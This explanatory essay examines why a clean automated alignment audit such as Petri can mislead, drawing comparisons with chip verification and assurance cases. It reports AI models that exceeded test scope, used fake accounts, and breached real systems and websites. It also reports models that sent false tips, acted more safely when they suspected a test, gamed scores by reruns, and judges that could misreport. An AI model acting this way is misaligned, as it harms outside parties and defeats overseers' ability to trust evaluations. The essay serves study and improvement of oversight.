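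Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a scenario offered a real opportunity to cheat or resembles their own work. The company does publish results for each environment, so a buyer can look at the ones closest to their intended use. But the 25 scenarios are spread over 11 environments, so each of those results would typically be based on only two or three scenarios.

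## What would a non-expert miss in a clean audit report?

A model can get good audit scores for reasons that have little to do with how it will behave in use. Experts have found several such reasons, usually by reading transcripts or checking the audit's setup. A person who sees only the scores, such as a manager choosing a model or a developer running Petri for the first time, may see no sign that anything is missing.

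No study appears to have given clean audit reports to non-experts and recorded what they overlooked, though researchers have measured auditing agents working alone and experts working with an agent's results. Claims about what non-experts would miss, including the ones here, are therefore inferences from how audits work and from what experts had to check.

### Behaviours nobody wrote a seed for

If no seed leads the auditing agent to a certain behaviour, the judge has nothing to score, and the report looks the same as it would for a model without that behaviour.

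Petri's default seeds have had gaps of this kind. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added scenarios about AI agents colluding, professional duties that conflict with ethics, private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing, and access to another model that lacks safety training. A user who had run the original 111 seeds a month earlier would have learned little about how a model behaves in these scenarios.

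Some misconduct is discovered only because someone was testing for something else. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network, an exercise called capture the flag. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

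At a rate of 9 in 43, ten runs of that situation would produce the behaviour at least once about 90% of the time. But an auditor whose seeds dealt with flattery, whistleblowing and reckless spending could run thousands of conversations without creating that situation.

The newest flaws are the least likely to have a test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that some failures are new in the most advanced models, while others seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark. An expert who follows incident reports may notice that a seed list is out of date. A non-expert can at least ask which behaviours the audit tried to bring out and compare them with the work the model will do.

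### A model that recognises the test

A circuit gives the same outputs for the same inputs and internal state, whether an engineer or a customer supplies them. In principle a language model does too, apart from some randomness in how it picks words. But the inputs in an audit are rarely identical to those in real use. A capable model may notice the difference, conclude that it is probably being tested, and act more cautiously. This recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can make a model look safer than it is.

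Some signs that the model is being tested come from the auditing agent's mistakes, such as an implausible user or a tool that gives inconsistent answers. Others come from the scenario itself, for example when it gives the model unusual authority. An auditor can correct the mistakes, but the seed may need the unusual authority to test the behaviour.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic therefore concentrated on the mistakes, using the rewritten seeds and the filter for unrealistic messages described earlier. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the filter alone and 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone.

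These are relative reductions, so if a model had voiced suspicion in 40% of transcripts, a 47.3% drop would still leave 21%. The researchers also worked only on suspicion that models voiced. They expect the changes to reduce unspoken suspicion too, but have no concrete evidence of how much. So a lower figure could mean that the scenarios became more convincing, or that the models mentioned their doubts less often.

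Interpreting test results takes judgement when the model has recognised that it is being tested. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite built around three extreme scenarios. According to the system card, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the model often stated that it was in a test. Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the scenarios in other runs too, and did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation. A non-expert running the same suite would have received the scores without any advice to disregard them.

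Experts also disagree about how much evaluation awareness matters. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model posed no significant risk of sabotage. News coverage by the Indian trading platform Upstox quotes the report as finding a "moderate effect" on alignment-related actions when the model suspected a test. The model generally complied more with safety expectations at those times. Anthropic still did not think evaluation awareness was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests, used interpretability tools and observed the model in pilot deployments. METR (2026), which reviewed the report in March, disagreed mainly on this point and saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment assessment's results.

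The dispute has continued with later models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That October, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published separate studies of the Mythos 5 incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree on whether the improvement came from training or from awareness of the test. Either would produce clean transcripts, but only better training would give a customer reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

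A user should ask how often the target said it suspected a test, and whether it behaved worse in the transcripts where it did not. Even then, a target may have behaved well in a realistic scenario only because it failed to notice a chance to misbehave, as some apparently did in Petri 2.0. Records of behaviour in real use are better evidence than this comparison.

### Mistakes by the judge

People learn about a judge's false alarms much more easily than about its misses. Someone will probably read a wrongly flagged transcript and notice the mistake, but a transcript with misbehaviour that the judge overlooked gets a good score, and a human may never read it.

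Attempts to reduce false alarms can increase misses. Suppose 10 of 2,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and the judge flags 9 of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. A person would have to read about 49 flagged transcripts to find the 9. A busy team might raise the threshold for flagging until there were few enough transcripts to read. The report would look cleaner, but it might also omit some of the 9 serious cases.

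A judge may also be biased towards models from its own developer, because it has probably had similar training and may share their standards for acceptable conduct. Anthropic reduced this risk in Petri 2.0 by having Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 score every transcript. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also among the targets, so each of them scored its own transcripts. If a model rated itself 0.06 too low on the scale from 0 to 1, averaging with two unbiased judges would reduce the error to 0.02. The published averages combine all three judges, so they don't show whether any model scored its own transcripts too leniently.

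Using several judges doesn't help if one model does most of the rest of the audit. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditing agent and judge. A model that doesn't classify a behaviour as a problem may neither create situations that elicit the behaviour nor mark it down.

Judges could also misreport on purpose. In case studies of agents that acted against a user's instructions, Anthropic describes models protecting another model, shaping an evaluation and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show that such conduct is possible, but not how often it happens in audits or whether judges favour models from their own family.

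It helps to ask the developer whether a person has read a random sample of the transcripts with good scores. If someone reads 100 of these and finds no misbehaviour, the share of all well-scored transcripts that contain missed misbehaviour is probably below about 3%, by the same calculation as for any clean sample.

### A different system in use

An audit applies to one version of a model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. The product may differ in any of these even if it has the same name.

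In its Petri 2.0 comparison, Anthropic ran its own models and OpenAI's with thinking (the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before answering) turned off. It did this to bring out more diverse behaviour, which is a sensible aim for a search. But a customer who turns thinking on is using a set-up that the comparison did not test.

Testers often remove safeguards to learn what the model itself can do, so their results may overstate what an ordinary user could get from the model. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with general-release models such as Claude Fable 5.

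A product may even contain more than one model. *Anthropic's AI Model Launch* (Miller, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out in June, it automatically passed queries on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biochemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Miller says that Anthropic had not disclosed this and that it affected about 5% of queries. An audit of Fable 5 alone would not cover Opus 4.8's answers, and an audit through the product would mix the behaviour of the two models.

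Further training can change a model too. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's audit score. A company that trains a model on a few thousand of its own examples might also change the model's behaviour substantially, for better or worse. When engineers change a chip, they can often use an equivalence check to prove that the new version behaves like the old one. Nobody can do this for two versions of a large language model, so someone has to repeat the audit.

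The length of the task also matters. Chen and colleagues ran audits of one, three and five turns in their main tests. They warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

Before relying on an audit, a user should find out which model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards it tested, and how long the longest task was, then compare these with the planned product. If they differ, running the same seeds on the actual product may be worth the effort.

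### False assumptions about the test environment

Testers sometimes assume that a model can reach only a simulation, or that it will use the real internet harmlessly. If either assumption is wrong, the audit can cause harm, and its results become harder to interpret.

In October 2026 Anthropic described several such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. They also bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee to access, and worked around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

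Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". A language model could not have seen anyone there. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

It considered four earlier incidents more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding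 between Anthropic and the partner.

Someone looking only at the results might have taken these runs for ordinary hacking exercises, since breaking into systems was the task. Even experts overlooked one incident. Anthropic found the first three incidents with an AI-led search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident from January.

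Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The scan tests the assumption that the environment is sealed, much as Intel turns a proof's assumptions into checks that run during simulation.

Anthropic has since added an automated monitor that runs during tests, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a review of recent tests, Anthropic also found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

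A false assumption also makes misbehaviour harder to interpret. Claude may have attacked real organisations because it believed they were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed such incidents on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. The Mythos 5 case suggests that false beliefs do not fully explain such attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed that scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

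*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but a simulated web is less like the one a deployed agent will use, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test. A user of the audit report should ask what the auditors assumed about the environment and whether anything checked those assumptions during the runs.

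### Training against the audit

An audit is most informative when nobody has used it to improve the model. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues shows how researchers can keep auditing separate from improving the model, and what happens when they combine the two.

The researchers built automated alignment researchers, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten failings, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, in small openly available models. Each agent read previous research, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent used the result to improve its next attempt. The process could continue for up to 48 hours.

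For each failing, Chen and colleagues withheld one additional benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then ran Petri, where the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every combination of failing and conversation length. This is good evidence of real improvement, because Petri had played no part in training the models or choosing the methods.

If they had, luck alone would have raised the score. Suppose 50 candidate models are equally good and their audit scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points. The highest-scoring of the 50 will land nearly seven points above its true level on average, and that advantage will tend to disappear in a fresh test. Some of the agents tried to exploit this effect. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agents re-ran the same model in the hope of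 a higher score.

Training can also teach a model to pass the test without correcting the underlying fault. For example, if a judge gives better scores to answers that contain a warning, a model may learn to add the warning and still provide the harmful advice. Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks because they found that improving a model on only one did not generalise. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game developers' own alignment benchmarks.

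In later experiments, the team did use Petri as the training target. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness or refusals of harmless requests. The 65% is still weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results, because Sonnet 5 was searching for methods that raise this score. An independent check would need scenarios and judges that were not used in the search.

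The main experiments also show that a passing result can hide a drop in performance. All ten reported methods passed a required check that they had not damaged the model's general abilities. Yet all ten lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. That test had only 200 questions, so the check could reliably rule out only larger drops than these. Chen and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but someone who saw only "passed" would probably assume that nothing had changed.

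Petri and its default seeds are public, so any developer can train against them. A buyer should ask whether the developer used these seeds, or similar ones, to train the model or choose between versions. A developer auditing its own model should set some scenarios aside until the end.

### A pass that depends on weakness

A model may do no harm because it is unwilling or because it is unable. An audit that records only whether harm occurred gives the same result in both cases, but if the model passed because it was unable, the result may not apply to the next model.

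*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers, who work for METR, thought the claim was probably right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

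A calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose harm occurs only if a model is able to cause it, the model is inclined to, and safeguards fail. If the chance that the model is able to cause harm is 1%, the risk is low even if the other two conditions are uncertain. If that chance rises to 50% with a later model and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 50 times as high, but an audit that measures only the model's inclinations would show no change.

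Anthropic's argument also depends partly on what its models can do. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It acknowledges in the same section that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger.

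A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers models that could speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this conclusion on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it applied to. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A pass that relies on a model's limited capabilities can therefore become outdated before anyone has measured the change.

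A non-expert who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would also miss the limits of the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions. A user should ask whether a pass depends on what the model can't yet do, and which new capability would require a new audit.

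### What a clean audit is still good for

Automated audits do find real flaws, and they are cheap enough to repeat. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Petri scores improved as performance on the separate public benchmarks rose, which suggests that an audit with suitable seeds measures something beyond one judge's taste. Automation can also search far more material than people could read. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, and a person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

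Several of the problems would also affect an expert working without an auditing agent. Experts can't write a scenario for a behaviour they haven't imagined, and a model may recognise their tests too. The Haiku 4.5 results that Anthropic withheld came from a fixed suite of three scenarios, not from an open-ended audit by an agent. A human misunderstanding left hacking tests connected to the internet, and human reviewers of Anthropic's risk report couldn't rule out misalignment.

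Automation makes some problems worse. One flawed judge model can affect thousands of scores at once. Automated scoring also makes it practical to try 50 versions of a model and keep the one with the best result, which few teams could do if experts had to audit each version by hand.

Experts' main advantage is that they can tell when a score needs an explanation, as Anthropic's researchers did with the lower scores for drastic actions in Petri 2.0. A non-expert could read the same transcripts, but would first need a reason to doubt a good result.

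## Could alignment auditing become a push-button sign-off?

A push-button sign-off would have to be reliable even when its user has no independent reason to doubt a good result. The chip checks that achieved this needed little extra specification and could analyse the whole design. Their engines were sound, returned failures that anyone could replay, and reported when a search was inconclusive.

Some audits come closer to a push-button sign-off than others. A regression test reruns a scenario in which an earlier model misbehaved. A comparison runs the same scenarios on a new model and its predecessor. The most ambitious audits would support a general claim that a model is aligned.

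| Feature of packaged chip checks | Regression test | Comparison with predecessor | General claim of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification at little extra cost | Yes, from the incident | Partly, since some changes are intended | No |
| Complete description that a tool can analyse | No | No | No |
| Sound engine | Only for recognising some failures | No | No |
| Failures that people can inspect and rerun | Yes | Mostly | Often |
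| "Inconclusive" as a possible result | Easy to add | Easy to add | Possible, but it would be the usual result |

### Narrow audits

The Mythos 5 incident, in which the model went beyond the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, could be turned into a regression test, because the record of the incident provides both the scenario and a definition of failure. In a sealed copy of the scenario, software could detect some of the misconduct, such as creating a fake account, without a judge.

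If a new model misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 did, 20 independent runs would all be clean less than 1% of the time. Twenty clean runs are strong evidence that the rate has fallen in this scenario, and a non-expert could run the test and read the result. They are weaker evidence that the behaviour has gone, because the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 14%. The new model's training data may also include reports of the incident, or its developer may have trained it on that scenario. Changing the details between runs would reduce both problems.

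Comparing a model with its predecessor resembles equivalence checking, in which the old version of a chip serves as the specification. But engineers expect the new circuit to produce the same outputs as the old one, whereas a developer wants a new model to behave differently in many ways. When the UK AI Security Institute audited four models, the two newest Claude models often refused to help with safety research. A comparison tool could have measured that difference automatically, but a person had to decide whether it mattered. A comparison also won't reveal a fault that a model shares with its predecessor.

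Small changes also take many conversations to detect. If a behaviour rises from 1% of conversations to 2%, an auditor needs about 2,300 independent conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% requires about 23,500 per model.

None of these audits has a description of the model that a tool can analyse. The weights are a complete description in that a computer can run them, but no tool can work out from them which conversations would lead to deception. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. A proof that treated the computer's rounded numbers as exact would be simpler, but it would not apply to the model that actually runs.

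Reporting inconclusive results would be much easier. An auditing tool could withhold its score if the target's output too often included claims that it was being tested, or if too few transcripts gave it a chance to misbehave. Anthropic made a similar decision by hand when it withheld test results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Users would no longer see a reassuring score from an audit that had tested very little, though someone would have to choose the thresholds.

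A general claim of alignment can't become a packaged check in this way. Nobody has defined alignment precisely enough for a tool to check it, and a search that finds no misalignment doesn't prove that a model is aligned.

### The argument from volume

Anthropic justified Petri by arguing that models can behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand. This argument has become stronger as models have taken on longer tasks and produced more transcripts. Many organisations that use AI have no alignment experts, so without automated audits they may have no audits at all.

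The history of chip verification supports the builders of auditing agents on this point. Chip companies adopted bounded model checking because it found bugs, even though it could miss others. An auditing agent can likewise be useful for the flaws it finds, even if it misses many.

This is a good argument for running automated audits widely and often, but not for relying on a clean result. Automation is necessary because there are so many possible behaviours, and for the same reason the agent will leave most of them untested.

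### Bloomfield and Rushby: argue the case and look for doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, judge in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that random testing, red-teaming and similar methods give "very low confidence" in AI systems. Engineers of critical software usually rely on a detailed understanding of how it works, which nobody has for a large neural network.

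Traditional safety engineering can be divided into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system should do, look for ways it could cause harm, and write safety requirements. They then check that the requirements deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished system meets the requirements. The last step is an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence justifies a claim of safety.

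According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry uses very little formal proof. They trace the failures that did occur to safety requirements that did not cover the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the requirements did not address a fault in a single sensor. Specification errors also caused three of the five bugs that Intel's proofs missed in the Core i7. An auditing agent automates the search for violations but leaves much of the hazard analysis to the people who write its seeds.

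An assurance case would require a developer to explain what a clean audit means. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about what was measured from the useful claim it is meant to support. In an audit, the measured claim might be that a judge found no deception in 1,000 transcripts, while the useful claim might be that the model will rarely deceive customers. The developer has to argue explicitly that the first claim supports the second.

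Others can then attach doubts to any part of the argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters. One defeater might be that the model recognised the test, and another that the product gives it different tools than the test did. The developer must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend having someone argue that the system is unsafe, which they call a counter-case, and checking whether the evidence fits that conclusion equally well. If a model behaves perfectly but remarks that it is being tested, its transcripts fit both a safe model and one that behaves well only when watched.

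This takes expert time, and new models come out often. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers will need to update their cases frequently, and they favour automating part of the work with approved templates for common arguments. They acknowledge that full cases are often very large, so they expect evaluators to give users a short statement of why the system is safe and under what conditions. Such a statement might serve a non-expert better than a score, but an expert would have to write it.

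Researchers have begun to try this approach on advanced AI. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used that case to experiment with outside review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, could use DeepMind's case as one component of its own safety case.

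Many businesses that buy access to a model are in RobotCorp's position. The hazards depend on the product, which the model's developer may know nothing about. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assign the first five steps, from describing the environment to checking the requirements, to the company that builds the application. Even an excellent audit by the model's developer could not replace that company's hazard analysis.

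### Guaranteed safe AI

Another group of researchers wants to design AI systems that people can prove safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines such a system by three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states the requirements the system must meet, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that it meets them. The world model serves much the same purpose as the constraints in chip verification, and the safety specification corresponds to the property.

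The main appeal of this approach is that nobody has to understand the neural network. Suppose an AI system proposes how to balance an electricity grid. A verifier could check each proposal against a model of the grid and let it through only if no power line can overload. Even if the AI were deceptive or mistaken, the lines would stay within their limits as long as the grid model was right.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that such models will be available for the most serious risks. He points out that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but its guarantee covered only faults inside the program, not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer.

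Dickson argues that serious AI risks usually involve people, whom nobody can model precisely. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone might require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers also lack the detailed measurements of a body or brain that such a simulation would need to start.

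Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. Restricting AI to narrow, verified tools would not solve the problem either, because a tool behaves like an agent when a user repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out each answer automatically.

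*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is always true, engineers can base a proof on it without knowing the temperature at any given moment. They can also monitor the running system and switch to a safer backup if it departs from the model.

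The reply applies the same idea to viruses. A verifier could compare every protein a virus makes with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any combination might let it enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body.

The example answers Dickson's point about simulation, but it also shows how a correct proof could miss a hazard. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing technique CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A check for viral entry would not cover that route. Someone would have to identify it as a hazard and add it to the specification, just as someone had to notice that the queue needed an overflow signal.

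Bloomfield and Rushby raise this problem too. They see guaranteed safe AI as an exception to the weak assurance methods in most AI safety frameworks, but find that it covers only three of their eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It does not explicitly address hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone parts.

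The two sides mostly agree about chatbots. Dickson doesn't expect anyone to prove that a chatbot will never misinform its users, and the reply concedes that natural language is too open for a formal safety specification. It proposes applications such as electricity grids and supply chains instead. Hatfield-Dodds also supports formally verified software but insists that it can't replace other work on AI safety. If guaranteed safe AI succeeds, it could reduce the need for behavioural audits in some narrow applications, but developers of general-purpose assistants would still need them.

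The British research agency ARIA, which funds work on this approach, has changed its plans. According to Ammann's programme plan *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), ARIA originally hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. It now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so it is concentrating on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (Dalrymple, 2025) names a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading candidate for a demonstration.

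ARIA also moved £18 million from developing its own AI to building verification tools, because AI had improved faster than it expected. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs but that major help with models and specifications would come too late. AI progress since then suggests the prediction about proofs was right. According to Ammann, as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully.

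### Can AI write the specification too?

Chip verification provides some early evidence on whether AI can replace the expertise needed to write specifications. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey used AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. These figures include older machine-learning and optimisation methods as well as recent AI models. Participants mainly used AI to find the causes of failures, generate tests and analyse coverage. They named trust, explainability, data and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing tools among the main barriers.

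Toolmakers are more optimistic about property writing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Fundamentals Remain Non-Negotiable In The New Verification Revolution* promotes a Siemens product that turns plain-language descriptions into properties. The article claims that AI dramatically reduces the expertise engineers need, but offers no measurements.

AI may not be needed for every property. Caroline Trippel's lab at Stanford uses templates to generate properties for general requirements, such as rules for how processors order memory operations, and proposes AI assistance for requirements specific to one design. This resembles the older division between formal apps and specialist proofs, except that AI now does some of the specialist's work.

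*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models write properties from written specifications for 83 designs. It checked each model's properties on a correct version of the design, then used the ones that held to look for planted faults. About 73% of GPT-5.2's valid properties held, and those caught only about 10% of the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more properties, of which about 55% held, and caught about 12% of the faults.

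The coverage figures help explain this. For GPT-5.2, the cones of influence contained about 62% of the design on average, but the proof cores contained only about 22%. Many of the properties were connected to a large part of the circuit but constrained little of what it did. Combining the properties from three runs helped, but even the best combined score was below 19%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are old models, so these numbers don't show what current models can do.

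*Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn et al., 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on bugs that ordinary tests had missed. The study started with 564 bugs planted in four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and selected 68 that changed the design's behaviour during the tests without causing a failure. Some of these bugs escaped because of how the tests worked. For a block that generates pulses, the test software silently discarded any pulse with unexpected timing, so a bug in that timing could never count as a failure.

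Opus 5.5 compared the documentation with recordings of the circuit's signals and found the effects of 55 of the 68 bugs. It then wrote properties to detect them. A formal tool tested 167 of these properties, and 71 correctly failed on the faulty design and held on the original, confirming 41 of the bugs. Another 86 failed on the original design, so the researchers counted them as wrong. Without the recordings and the analysis based on them, the AI's properties caught only 11 bugs.

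Most of the wrong properties matched the documentation. The documentation for one block, which sends out patterns of bits, said that disabling a channel has the same effect as a reset. In the actual design, a disabled channel stayed active until it had finished its pattern. All 31 wrong properties for that block came from this contradiction.

The researchers could reject these properties automatically because they had the original design as a reference, but a real project has no version known to be free of bugs. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues say an engineer would have to examine each failure and decide whether the design or the property was wrong. For the disabled channel, that means finding out what the chip's designers intended, which requires knowledge of the project more than of formal logic.

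AI-written properties also have the familiar limits of human-written ones. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) warns of vacuous passes, and *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cautions against treating a high mutation score as proof that a specification is correct.

Even so, an engineer with an AI-written property has an advantage over a user with an AI-written audit. If the formal search finishes, the engineer knows whether the circuit meets the property, whoever wrote it. An audit generated by Petri's add-on Bloom still depends on an AI judge. The user can't be sure that the audit tests the right behaviour, or even that the target met the audit's standard.

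Auditors could partly check an audit by running it on models with and without an implanted behaviour, as Anthropic did with the tests from its evaluation builder agent. They could also examine tests that passed. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues did this by having a separate model compare clean transcripts with a written description of how the target should behave. The separate model might find misconduct that the original judge's scoring dimensions didn't cover, but a person would still have to review its findings.

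### Who pays for an escape, and who can stop a release?

Chip verification engineers usually work for the company whose design they check, but that company has a strong financial reason to look for faults before manufacture. It bears much of the cost of any they miss, which may include a re-spin or, as with Intel's Pentium, replacing chips already sold.

AI developers directly bear less of the harm from their failures than chipmakers do. They can change or withdraw a hosted model without manufacturing anything, and the harm it has already caused may fall on other people. When Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, they affected government agencies that had no part in the tests. The difference between the industries is one of degree, though. Spectre and Meltdown put chip customers' data at risk, and an AI developer can lose its customers after a serious failure.

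Developers should have stronger evidence before a release that would be harder to withdraw. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone notices, and whether recovery would be possible. An automated audit might be enough for a small, closely monitored trial of a hosted model. Publishing a model's weights requires much stronger evidence, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

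Alignment tests can already stop a release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

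This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay because of an alignment result. But OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision. The case doesn't show how a company under greater commercial pressure would respond to the same result, or how a company would treat a model that narrowly failed.

The European Commission has had the power since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine of that size could give a developer a reason to look for faults that would otherwise cost it little.

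Britain's arrangements are weaker. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in regulation, including the lack of statutory powers of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and the power to stop.

A regulator with legal authority would still have to decide what a model should have to pass. A standard set of seeds and a maximum score would make the test cheap and the same for every company, but would also give developers a strong reason to train their models on that set. The regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret and changing them regularly, but it would need experts to write new ones and investigate suspiciously good results.

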